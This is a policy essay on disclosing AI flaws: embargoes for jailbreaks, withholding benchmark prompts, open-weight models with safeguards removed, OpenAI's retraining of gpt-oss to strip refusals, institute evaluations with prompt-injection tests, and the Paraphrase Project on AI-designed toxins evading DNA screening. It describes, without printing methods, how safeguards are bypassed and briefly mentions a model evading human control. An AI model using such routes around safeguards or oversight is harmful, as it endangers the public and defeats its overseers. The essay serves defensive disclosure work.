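Project Zero is willing to publish unfixed flaws partly because it thinks this barely helps attackers. Its reports usually cover one step of a longer attack, and Project Zero argues that anyone able to build the other steps could find a replacement flaw. This argument is weak for a universal jailbreak, because anyone who copies the prompt can use it straight away. Automatically publishing a working prompt on day 90 could give dangerous help to people who could never have found the jailbreak themselves.

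Waiting for a verified repair is meant to avoid publishing a flaw that still works. Google will automatically publish reports that earned at least $10,000, 30 days after the fix, so a report of a flaw it never fixes gets no automatic date. Jailbreak repairs are also hard to verify. The embargo may end with the weakness still in place if only the original prompt has to fail, but requiring every close variant to fail may mean it never ends.

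When a software vendor tells Project Zero that it won't patch a flaw, the team publishes the details at once and treats the report as an ordinary bug. AI developers that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes come close to saying in advance that they won't fix them, so they have little ground to object if a finder publishes a jailbreak that produces rude jokes. Immediate publication is too dangerous for jailbreaks that help with weapons, because the people who could be harmed had no part in the developer's decision.

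Early notice gives the public some information before a deadline passes or a fix is ready. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor and product affected, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Willis (2025) describes the notice as an alert that does not show attackers how to exploit the flaw. It is mainly for companies that build another firm's component into their own products and often learn of a fix late.

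A similar notice about a jailbreak would help businesses that build on a closed model, because they could watch for misuse or add a filter before the developer finishes its repair. Anyone could also see how long a report had been open, and so which developers are slow. Attackers already know that leading models have jailbreaks, so the developer's name and a date would add little, though the notice might encourage them to look for this one. If the jailbreak concerns biology, the finder could leave that out of the notice until the developer has responded.

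Project Zero ignores severity when it sets dates, because a more severe flaw isn't necessarily easier to find. Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe flaws because they can do more damage. A severe jailbreak calls for both a faster repair and more caution about publishing, so one date can't serve both purposes. A finder could give the developer of a closed model 30 days to respond to a severe jailbreak and publish a general account after 45 days, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The account would name the model, the broad type of harm, the dates and the result of a retest. The working prompt would have no automatic release date.

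These periods are a judgement and could be too short for repairs that involve retraining. CERT/CC gave developers between 17 and 50 days before publishing its April 2025 note on two jailbreaks, while AISI and OpenAI worked on biological safeguards for about three months. A coordinator could extend the embargo once, after seeing evidence of progress. The developer shouldn't be able to extend it alone, because it would then again have no fixed end.

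Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that their clearinghouse tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies about a flaw at the same time, under one limited embargo. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help finders publish under their own names and would release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long it takes to repair each model. The statistics would be useful even if many individual accounts had to stay vague.

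### Keeping the prompts back

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that builds tests for AI systems, has practiced permanent withholding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with known types of jailbreak. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them.

The consortium decided separately what to release at each level of detail. It published an overall grade for each model, and combined results for all eight models by type of harm and type of attack. It withheld the attack prompts and code, and the results showing which model was weakest on which subject. Someone planning an attack could use those results to choose a model. MLCommons keeps the full records, including timestamps and model answers, for auditors and researchers it authorises.

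Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be undone, whether attackers lacked information or materials, and whether the content had any lawful use. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results for all the models combined. They examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, because such content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to this abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them later.

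MLCommons hasn't yet published results for particular models and types of harm because the measurements aren't precise enough. Each type of harm had only 24 starting prompts, and the software that graded the answers made more errors than MLCommons had aimed for. The consortium will publish these results only with a margin of error. That is a sensible condition for any evaluator, since an inaccurate claim that a model is easy to jailbreak could attract attackers and unfairly damage its developer.

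Keeping test prompts secret also keeps the test useful. If MLCommons published the prompts, developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts without making the models safer against others. Maple and colleagues would therefore tell developers about the general weakness but withhold the test prompts. Someone reporting a single jailbreak, however, should give the developer the working prompt, which the developer needs to reproduce and fix the flaw.

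The main weakness of this approach is that MLCommons controls who can check its work. So far a member organisation has reviewed the attack code, but MLCommons's members include companies that develop models. An institute in a country with no member would need a clear way to apply for access, and an explanation if MLCommons refused.

Withholding a prompt for years also carries risks that a short embargo avoids. Stanley worried that the companies behind public chatbots might train on confidential reports and later reveal them to other users. Dahlman thought 90 days was probably too short for this to be the main concern, because training a large model takes longer. But five years of secrecy could span several rounds of training. Evaluators should therefore avoid entering such prompts into outside AI services wherever they can, and review each year whether secrecy still protects anyone. If a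 prompt has already leaked, or no longer works on any model in use, they could release it to other researchers.

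## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

A jailbreak of an open-weight model may keep working for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A flaw report can still help, but mostly by reaching people other than the developer.

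### Where the flaw goes

By the time a finder reports a flaw in a model that its developer released on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, other users may have uploaded copies. Some will have compressed the model by storing each parameter less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Others will have fine-tuned it, which means training it further on their own examples. Companies called inference providers may also run the model on their servers and sell access to it.

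| Form of the model | Who can act on a report | Who would learn of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | The developer, by publishing a corrected version | People who follow the developer's announcements |
| Copies and compressed versions | The uploader, or the site that hosts the files | People who check the uploader's page, if the uploader updates it |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Whoever did the fine-tuning | That person's users, if they hear about it |
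| Hosted services | The inference provider, by changing the version or adding a filter | The provider's customers, if it tells them |
| Private copies | Only the person who has the copy | Only someone who looks for news of it |

Modified versions account for a large share of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads on Hugging Face went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further general training and 4% to compressed ones. About 7% went to models modified at least twice. Correcting the original model does not automatically correct any of these versions. A company that had fine-tuned the old version for legal work would have to repeat the training on the corrected version and test the result.

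Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues note, so a fine-tuned version may have a flaw that the original never had. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on disclosure policy, argued in May 2026 that its readers who run reporting programmes need guidance that accounts for fine-tuned versions nobody controls.

A finder also has to say which version they tested and where it ran. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. CAISI ran a compressed version on its own servers because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to users. CAISI warned that the same model might give different results on a commercial service, especially in tests of safeguards.

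Inference providers have more influence over how the largest models are used. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes. Few people could run a model that large at home, so many will use a provider, which can add a filter. But a well-funded attacker can rent suitable hardware, and compression lowers the cost for everyone else.

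### Users who avoid the correction and users who want it

Someone who wants harmful help can keep the old version or download one without safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safeguards. Two thirds (8,164) held compressed copies, and only 3,471 held original modified models. These counts are a rough measure of supply because several repositories can contain the same weights and an AI model classified them. The paper also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a model without safeguards.

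These versions rarely refuse, even without a special prompt, so attackers who can get one have less use for an ordinary jailbreak. Fixing the jailbreak is also less useful, because a developer might block it perfectly in its next release and have almost no effect on the people most likely to misuse the model.

If the same model is vulnerable to prompt injection, the deployer is a potential victim and so has good reason to update. CAISI warned in its 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models that their security shortcomings could put application developers and consumers at risk. An advisory can recommend that deployers install a corrected version, choose another model, or require a person's approval before an agent sends an email or deletes a file.

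CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 gave deployers some of this information. CAISI had the model work with simulated emails, calendars and documents that contained hidden instructions. GLM-5.2 was not hijacked by any of the public attacks CAISI tried. It also withstood more rounds of automated attack than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed US models. These results help companies choose a model for an email assistant, but are irrelevant to someone who wants the model's help with a crime.

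Even a deployer willing to act on an advisory may miss it. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a redistributed copy of an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, includes documentation on resisting prompt injection. If Meta corrected the original documentation, users of the copy would still see the old version until the uploader changed it.

### The comparison with unsupported software

Old software also stays in use after its maker stops fixing it. Owners of the unsupported Gigabyte motherboards, for example, got a warning but no patch. A company may keep an old AI model because replacing it would mean testing its whole product again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts it as a benefit that the provider can't change or withdraw a model that a business depends on.

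The comparison with outdated software works for prompt injection, because a deployer who can't update the model can at least isolate it from sensitive data. It fails for jailbreaks, because a network administrator can scan for outdated software and disconnect it, but a fraud victim can't find and disconnect a model on the fraudster's computer.

Open-weight models also have an advantage over most unsupported software, because skilled deployers can repair them even if the developer has lost interest or gone out of business. A deployer can retrain a model to resist a reported prompt injection and share the corrected version, whereas the owner of an old motherboard usually can't rewrite its firmware. Other deployers would still have to decide whether to trust the repair, but they can test it themselves.

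### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

The best time to find a flaw in an open-weight model is before release, when the developer can still retrain the model or keep it closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. *OpenAI publishes new open models*, from heise online, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that more safety tests were needed.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

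The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it in two dangerous subjects, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

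OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means a model can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

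The cyber training made little difference. Any improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model failed the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching downloaded code for vulnerabilities, but would risk detection by making them against a live system.

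OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either subject, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This is much better evidence than the released version's refusal rate, because an attacker can remove the refusals. But OpenAI may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, because its training sets were fairly small, its tools were basic, and it didn't try restoring the biological material it had filtered out of the original training data.

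OpenAI also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. The comparison has a more serious weakness as a way to decide which models to release. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of acceptable releases could lead to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers must also consider absolute risk.

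### Releases in 2026

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The later public evaluations of leading Chinese models don't make up for the lack of reported pre-release tests.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June without reporting any results on safeguards, agent security or cyber capabilities. CAISI then found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but did not refuse to develop exploits in any of 10 longer agent tasks. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

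Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave evaluators a short period to test it first. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment that found the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of 10 attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was still well behind the best closed models. On 41 exploit-development tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

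Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July as planned. The assessment gives no sign that the institutes asked for a delay, and it reports no attempt to retrain the model to make it more dangerous. Offering a model as a service first is still useful, because the developer can respond to reports while it controls every copy. Eleven days is long enough to find an obvious problem but probably too short to retrain and retest a large model.

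Test results without safeguards matter so much for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology when it tested a closed model without safeguards. With safeguards, and with the model available only through Meta's own chat service, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. That lower rating would no longer hold if Meta published the weights.

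Developers can start testing for this without OpenAI's budget. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides tools for comparing a model with and without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues estimate that some retraining attacks may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer has little excuse for skipping tests this cheap, although they can't show what a well-funded attacker would achieve.

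### What CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation could change

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, after DeepSeek had released the weights. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

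Judging by DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as leading US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On difficult cybersecurity challenges, CAISI estimated a success rate of 32% for V4 Pro, against 71% for GPT-5.5. But V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

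These results could change a buyer's choice of model or a defender's estimate of what attackers can do, but they could not remove any ability from copies already in use. Even if CAISI had found a dangerous capability that DeepSeek had missed, DeepSeek could only have warned people and stopped offering the model. CAISI measured only capability and cost, not how easily the model's safeguards fail. AISI later reported that V4 Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks and that AISI's testers got past these refusals with little effort.

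Open weights made this kind of independent check much easier. CAISI could run V4 Pro on servers it chose, without relying on DeepSeek for access. An institute in another country can test the same file, even years later, and publish a disagreement without asking anyone. Access to weights also lets outsiders study a model's internal workings, which they usually can't do with closed models. Some of AISI's own research is of this kind.

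### Who can still use a report

A report to a hosting site can make a harmful version harder to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face with weakened or missing safeguards, downloaded an average of 15,461 times each. Hugging Face had labelled only 16.52% of them as not for all audiences. Some of these models have lawful uses, such as fiction or safety research, so the low rate doesn't prove neglect. But it suggests that a general complaint about unsafe models will achieve little. A finder should name the repository, describe what makes the model unusually dangerous and list any copies. Methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights could help find more copies.

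Inference providers can do more because they see the requests. OpenAI has released an open-weight classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, that applies a policy written by whoever runs it, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. A provider that learns of a new kind of misuse could add it to the policy the same day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* says that a similar internal tool lets OpenAI update policies faster than it could by retraining a classifier, though this kind of tool is slower and needs more computing power. The classifier protects only that provider's service, and anyone running the flawed model privately can leave the classifier out.

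Providers need to receive reports directly because they can't count on the developer to pass them on. Hugging Face worked with Longpre and colleagues on FLARE-AI, which could make it easier to include hosts. A coordinator could also keep a list of the largest providers for each popular model, which finders are unlikely to have.

The developer can use the report in its next model, but better refusal training won't be enough. Removing dangerous material before training seems more promising, because a model that never learned something is harder to retrain for misuse, though the evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which removing material on a whole scientific field worked well. But OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Defences added after training are weaker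 still, and the best ones that independent testers have checked failed after a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. If a report shows that a model's safety depends on refusals, the developer may have to withhold its successor's weights.

People defending computer networks can also prepare without waiting for a report about an open-weight model. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models four to seven months later, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Finding a dangerous capability in a closed model therefore gives defenders some warning of what attackers may soon be able to run privately. The estimate is uncertain. AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on short cyber tasks, but in a simulated network attack V4 Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. Biosecurity defenders would need different information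 and probably more time.

### Whether an embargo still helps

The argument against an embargo is that it protects nobody once the weights are public. The developer can't repair existing copies, so there is no fix to wait for. Attackers can test the model on their own computers without triggering alerts or losing an account, and they can download versions without safeguards. An embargo also keeps deployers from learning about a flaw that affects them, and may let the developer keep promoting the model as safe.

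Supporters of an embargo can answer that many attackers lack the skill to find a method but could copy a published one. A delay also gives inference providers time to add filters and defenders time to prepare. Suppose publication would lead to *h* extra harmful uses a day until providers respond, which takes them *d* days. Warning providers privately and waiting *d* days before publishing could prevent up to *hd* harmful uses. If nobody warns them, the delay mostly postpones the unprotected period.

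The disagreement is largely about the size of *h*, which depends on the finding. For an ordinary jailbreak of a model that already has versions without safeguards, *h* is close to zero, so a long embargo has little benefit. The finder should first check whether the jailbreak also works on closed models. If it does, publishing it would expose services that their developers could still fix, so the finder should coordinate with those developers, as with any transferable jailbreak.

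A prompt injection that affects thousands of deployed assistants is different from a jailbreak because attackers can't get the same result by removing refusals from their own copy of the model. An embargo of 30 to 45 days would give the developer time to prepare a corrected version and providers time to install it. The advisory should then come out even if many deployers haven't updated, since it may be the only way to reach people who use copies or fine-tuned versions of the model.

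The case for secrecy is strongest when a finder discovers how to make an open-weight model much more capable of harm than anyone had realised. Attackers wouldn't gain that knowledge by removing the model's refusals, and no later update could take it away from them. OpenAI set a reasonable precedent with gpt-oss when it published the test results and a general account of the training, but withheld the retrained models and the details that would have helped someone reproduce them. A finder with a more alarming result could publish even less at first, while privately warning the people who need to prepare. Since no repair will end such an embargo, the finder and coordinator should agree at the start on a date to review it.

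## Disclosing findings about dangerous capabilities

When evaluators find a dangerous capability, the developer's engineers often have no flaw to fix. For example, a developer probably wanted its model to be very good at finding security holes in software, because programmers use the same skill to repair their own code.

The developer of a model with a dangerous capability can restrict access to the model, delay its release or protect its trained parameters from theft. But it usually cannot block attackers from using the capability while keeping it available to defenders. Competitors may also build equally capable models within months. The people best able to reduce the harm often work outside AI companies, and the information they need from a report depends on the danger.

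| Finding | Who can reduce the harm | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model finds and exploits software flaws | Software maintainers, and operators of systems such as power grids | Patch the flaws and isolate weak systems | The flaws themselves, or early access to the model |
| A design tool produces harmful proteins that DNA screening misses | DNA synthesis firms and makers of screening software | Improve the screening | Examples to test against, under strict control |
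| A model gives novices real help with a known disease | Health agencies | Prepare tests and treatments, and watch for outbreaks | The type of threat and how soon others could have such a model |
| A model evades human control | The developer and the companies that run its servers | Contain the model or shut it down | Which model it is, where it runs and what it did |

Evaluators sometimes jailbreak a closed model to measure what it can do. The developer then needs the jailbreak, but a health agency needs only the conclusion. Splitting the report keeps the working prompt away from people who can't use it to fix the model. The two parts can also have different publication dates, because the developer may fix the jailbreak in a week, while the agency may need years to prepare for models that offer the same help without safeguards.

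### Who reports and who receives the warning

O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed adapting CVD to findings about dangerous capabilities after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A dual-use capability can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. The proposal is meant to give people who can respond as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

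The finder may be the developer, a contractor, a government institute or an independent researcher. The finder reports to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably an office of the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", which include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and DNA synthesis firms. For each type of threat, one agency leads a working group of defenders that checks the finding and organises a response. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the health department lead on biological weapons and CISA on cyberattacks. The coordinator itself would handle threats that no existing agency covers, such as a model that can copy itself and act without supervision.

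In one of the paper's two hypothetical cases, a developer discovers midway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA repeats the test and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies then use the model to find and patch vulnerabilities in several industries. A hostile country builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks achieve little.

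The other case involves an AI tool for designing viruses. Academic researchers test a new version before release and find that more of its designs are likely to work. They tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator if the law requires it. If the developer doesn't, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves. The agencies then confirm the finding in a government laboratory, ask the developer to check who its users are, and work with DNA firms on better screening.

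A report would identify the model, list the tests and their results, describe the developer's protective measures and state how much computing power went into training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a thief could use to build a competing model.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is cheap for a government, but persuading people to report may be harder than funding the coordinator. Companies fear leaks of trade secrets, and an independent researcher could break the law just by receiving nuclear secrets from a model, or by making a banned substance to prove that a model's instructions work. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for finders.

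The plan works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. In the cyber case, defenders have a year, which now looks optimistic. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models match the best closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, which suggests that defenders would have about half a year.

### The pieces that exist

In 2024 US developers had to report some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement. O'Brien and colleagues had already doubted that BIS could share such reports widely enough with other agencies. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a follow-up memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, nevertheless asked Congress to make BIS the coordinator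 and fund it.

Parts of the plan now exist for cyberattacks. Anthropic gives defenders early access under Project Glasswing, much as in the hypothetical cyber case, though a government coordinator might have chosen different partners. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse, can help with the software flaws that such a model finds, but published descriptions of its role don't include warning people about the model. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't help a hospital or a DNA firm unless somebody passes a warning on to them.

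According to War on the Rocks, government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI, while the arrangements for cyber threats are fairly well developed.

New laws may bring more findings to governments. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common format for reporting risks from models that companies use internally, which would cover California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The report comes from IAPS, the think tank where O'Brien and his co-authors on the memo worked. IAPS notes that companies run their most capable models in house for weeks before release. A warning would be most useful in those weeks, but only if the government office that receives it forwards it to people who can act.

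### A gap in DNA screening

The best-documented disclosure of a dangerous capability in biology began in autumn 2023, before O'Brien and colleagues published their plan. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was organising a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a case study. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether free AI tools for designing proteins could help someone get a toxin past the checks at DNA synthesis firms. Their work became the Paraphrase Project.

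DNA synthesis firms make DNA to order, and laboratories use it to produce proteins. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* considers these orders the most promising place to stop misuse, because the firm can see who the customer is and what they want. Most firms use software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences and flags close matches.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the weakness to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. An AI tool can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function, and software that looks for familiar sequences may miss the new version. Horvitz and Wittmann designed thousands of variants of a well-known toxin on a computer and asked two large DNA firms, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them, and neither firm's screening detected the variants.

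The two researchers finished an internal report on 27 October 2023. On Microsoft's podcast, Horvitz said they then shared it quietly with a few trusted contacts, some in government. They also told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The consortium has more than 40 member organisations in 10 countries, so it could reach many of the affected firms at once.

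Horvitz and Wittmann then formed a team with DNA firms, makers of screening software, a university researcher and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva. The team tested four screening tools on redesigned versions of many dangerous proteins, and the tools' makers developed and installed patches during the project. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

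Before the patches, not all four tools could reliably detect the redesigned sequences. Afterwards, they caught an average of 97% of the sequences that were more likely, by computer estimates, to work like the natural protein, according to the team's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Focusing on these sequences is sensible because a variant that does nothing is little threat, but the figure depends on the accuracy of the estimates. One tool could also have performed much worse than the average.

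A 3% miss rate is less alarming if the firm also checks its customers. If each variant had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who ordered ten would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one past the software. But they would also trigger nearly ten flags on average, and the firm would know who had placed the order.

The preprint, which described the weakness, came out 13 to 14 months after the internal report, ending the embargo on the general finding. The Science paper followed on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the report.

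### What the patches leave open

A customer might order a dangerous sequence in short pieces to make it harder to recognise. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested the four patched tools against this tactic. Two handled short pieces well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous ones, and the fourth flagged too many harmless sequences, but different versions from the same two makers did better. The researchers used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had caught when whole, so the test provides little evidence about sequences that several tools had missed.

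The larger problem is that these screening tools still rely on similarity to known sequences. Wittmann and colleagues think current design tools are largely unable to make working proteins that look very different from natural ones, and a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins supports this. But they expect today's screening software to stop working against design tools that gain this ability. The longer-term fix is to screen proteins by their predicted function. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, but Wittmann and colleagues report that no such system is ready for use.

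A patch also protects only the firms that install it. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening DNA orders, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026). Attackers could still look for a firm that doesn't screen or that uses an old version of the software.

### How closely the project followed CVD

Horvitz and his colleagues consulted Microsoft's security staff about handling a "zero-day", a flaw that defenders don't yet know about, and modelled their response on a computer emergency response team. Like finders of software flaws, they reported privately, warned several affected companies, helped test the repairs and published afterwards.

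The main difference was that the team repaired the screening software instead of the AI design tools. The tools were working as intended, and scientists use them to develop medicines. They were also open source, so their developers could not have withdrawn existing copies. The screening software belonged to other companies and had nothing to do with training the AI.

The project also had no established coordinator. Horvitz could take his finding directly to the chief executives of DNA firms, but a graduate student with the same result might not have got a reply. IBBIS or the consortium could act as coordinator by publishing a reporting address and promising to contact affected firms.

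The published accounts don't mention a publication date set in advance, so a slow firm would have faced less pressure than under a normal software embargo. This did little harm because the firms cooperated, and several of their employees became co-authors. That arrangement probably sped up the repairs, but it also meant people who built the tools helped measure how well the patches worked. Independent tests would make the 97% figure more convincing.

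The team also had to decide whom it could safely tell. It reasoned that it could include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. In Microsoft's account, Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, compares keeping the secret from such people to building a door behind someone who has already come in. Telling them adds little to what they could find out alone, but they may not be trustworthy, and they may never have thought of trying the experiment. Some people who couldn't repeat it, such as a DNA firm's manager, may also need to know so that they can pay for the repair.

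In ordinary CVD, the technical details usually become public once a patch is available. The Paraphrase team published its general findings but withheld the sensitive data. Researchers who want the data behind the 2026 follow-up must request it through IBBIS. For biology, this is better than full publication because the data could help someone defeat an unpatched tool or test new ways around a patched one.

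### What others can check at each level of detail

An evaluator can publish a finding about a language model's capabilities at four levels of detail. The most detailed level includes the elicitation method, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training the evaluator used to bring out the model's full ability.

| What the evaluator publishes | What others can check | What attackers may gain |
|---|---|---|
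| The model crossed a danger threshold | Almost nothing | A reason to try this model |
| The score, with the number of attempts and the test conditions | Whether the result supports the conclusion | A guide to which model is best for which task |
| The test items | Whether the test measures real danger, and whether other models pass it | In some subjects, a list of the difficult steps |
| The elicitation method | Whether the same result appears again | A way to get the same help |

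When a report says only whether a model crossed a threshold, readers have to trust the evaluator, and developers have reasons to overstate or understate the danger. Admitting a danger can delay a product, but it can also advertise how capable the product is. Publishing the score and the number of attempts makes the claim much easier to judge and reveals little sensitive information. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, for instance, the model completed a simulated network attack once in 10 attempts. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

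Evidence that a model is safe needs more detail than evidence that it is dangerous. One confirmed success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only show that the tester used poor methods. A developer that reports that its model is below a threshold should therefore describe, at least in general terms, how hard it tried to raise the model's score, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

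It is harder to decide whether to publish test items. Cybersecurity items are often practice systems built to be vulnerable, and publishing them does little harm, except that developers can train on the answers. Questions about making a biological weapon may show an attacker which problems experts find hard, even without the answers. The elicitation method is the most dangerous part to publish, because anyone with access to the model could use it to get the same help.

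An evaluator can have a finding checked without making the test items or method public by giving both to a second team in confidence. The second team can then publish whether it got a similar score, and should be free to disagree in public. Readers would still have to trust two organisations, but that is better than trusting one, particularly if the second has no commercial tie to the developer.

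Secrecy can also keep useful information from defenders. In their 2026 paper, Wittmann and colleagues identify the four screening tools only by number, although they warn that the tools' uneven performance is a risk for DNA firms choosing between them. Withholding the names keeps attackers from learning which tool is weakest, but also prevents firms from choosing the best one. IBBIS could give the names to verified DNA firms, which clearly need them and have a strong reason to keep them private.

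### When secrecy should start and stop

An embargo on a capability finding is worthwhile when the model gives attackers serious help beyond what they can already get and somebody can use the delay to reduce the harm. If nobody can act, keeping the general finding secret leaves the public uninformed for little benefit, though the evaluator should still withhold details that would help an attacker.

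The evaluator should warn the main defenders as soon as the evidence looks credible, and label the warning as unconfirmed while a second team repeats the test. Waiting for certainty could use up most of the time defenders have to respond. But reporting every small improvement would soon exhaust the people who read the reports, and some of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried about dangers that build up through small gains in ability. Evaluators could deal with both problems by agreeing in advance on a level of ability that triggers a warning, and measuring each new model against that level instead of against the previous model.

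The embargo on the general finding should end when defenders have their main countermeasures in place, as the Paraphrase team's did after the screening tools had patches. It should end sooner if someone else publishes the finding or attackers start using the capability. A developer that releases the model to the public should disclose the general finding by the release date, because users can then discover the capability themselves. The finder and the defenders also need to set a date for reviewing the embargo in case none of these happens.

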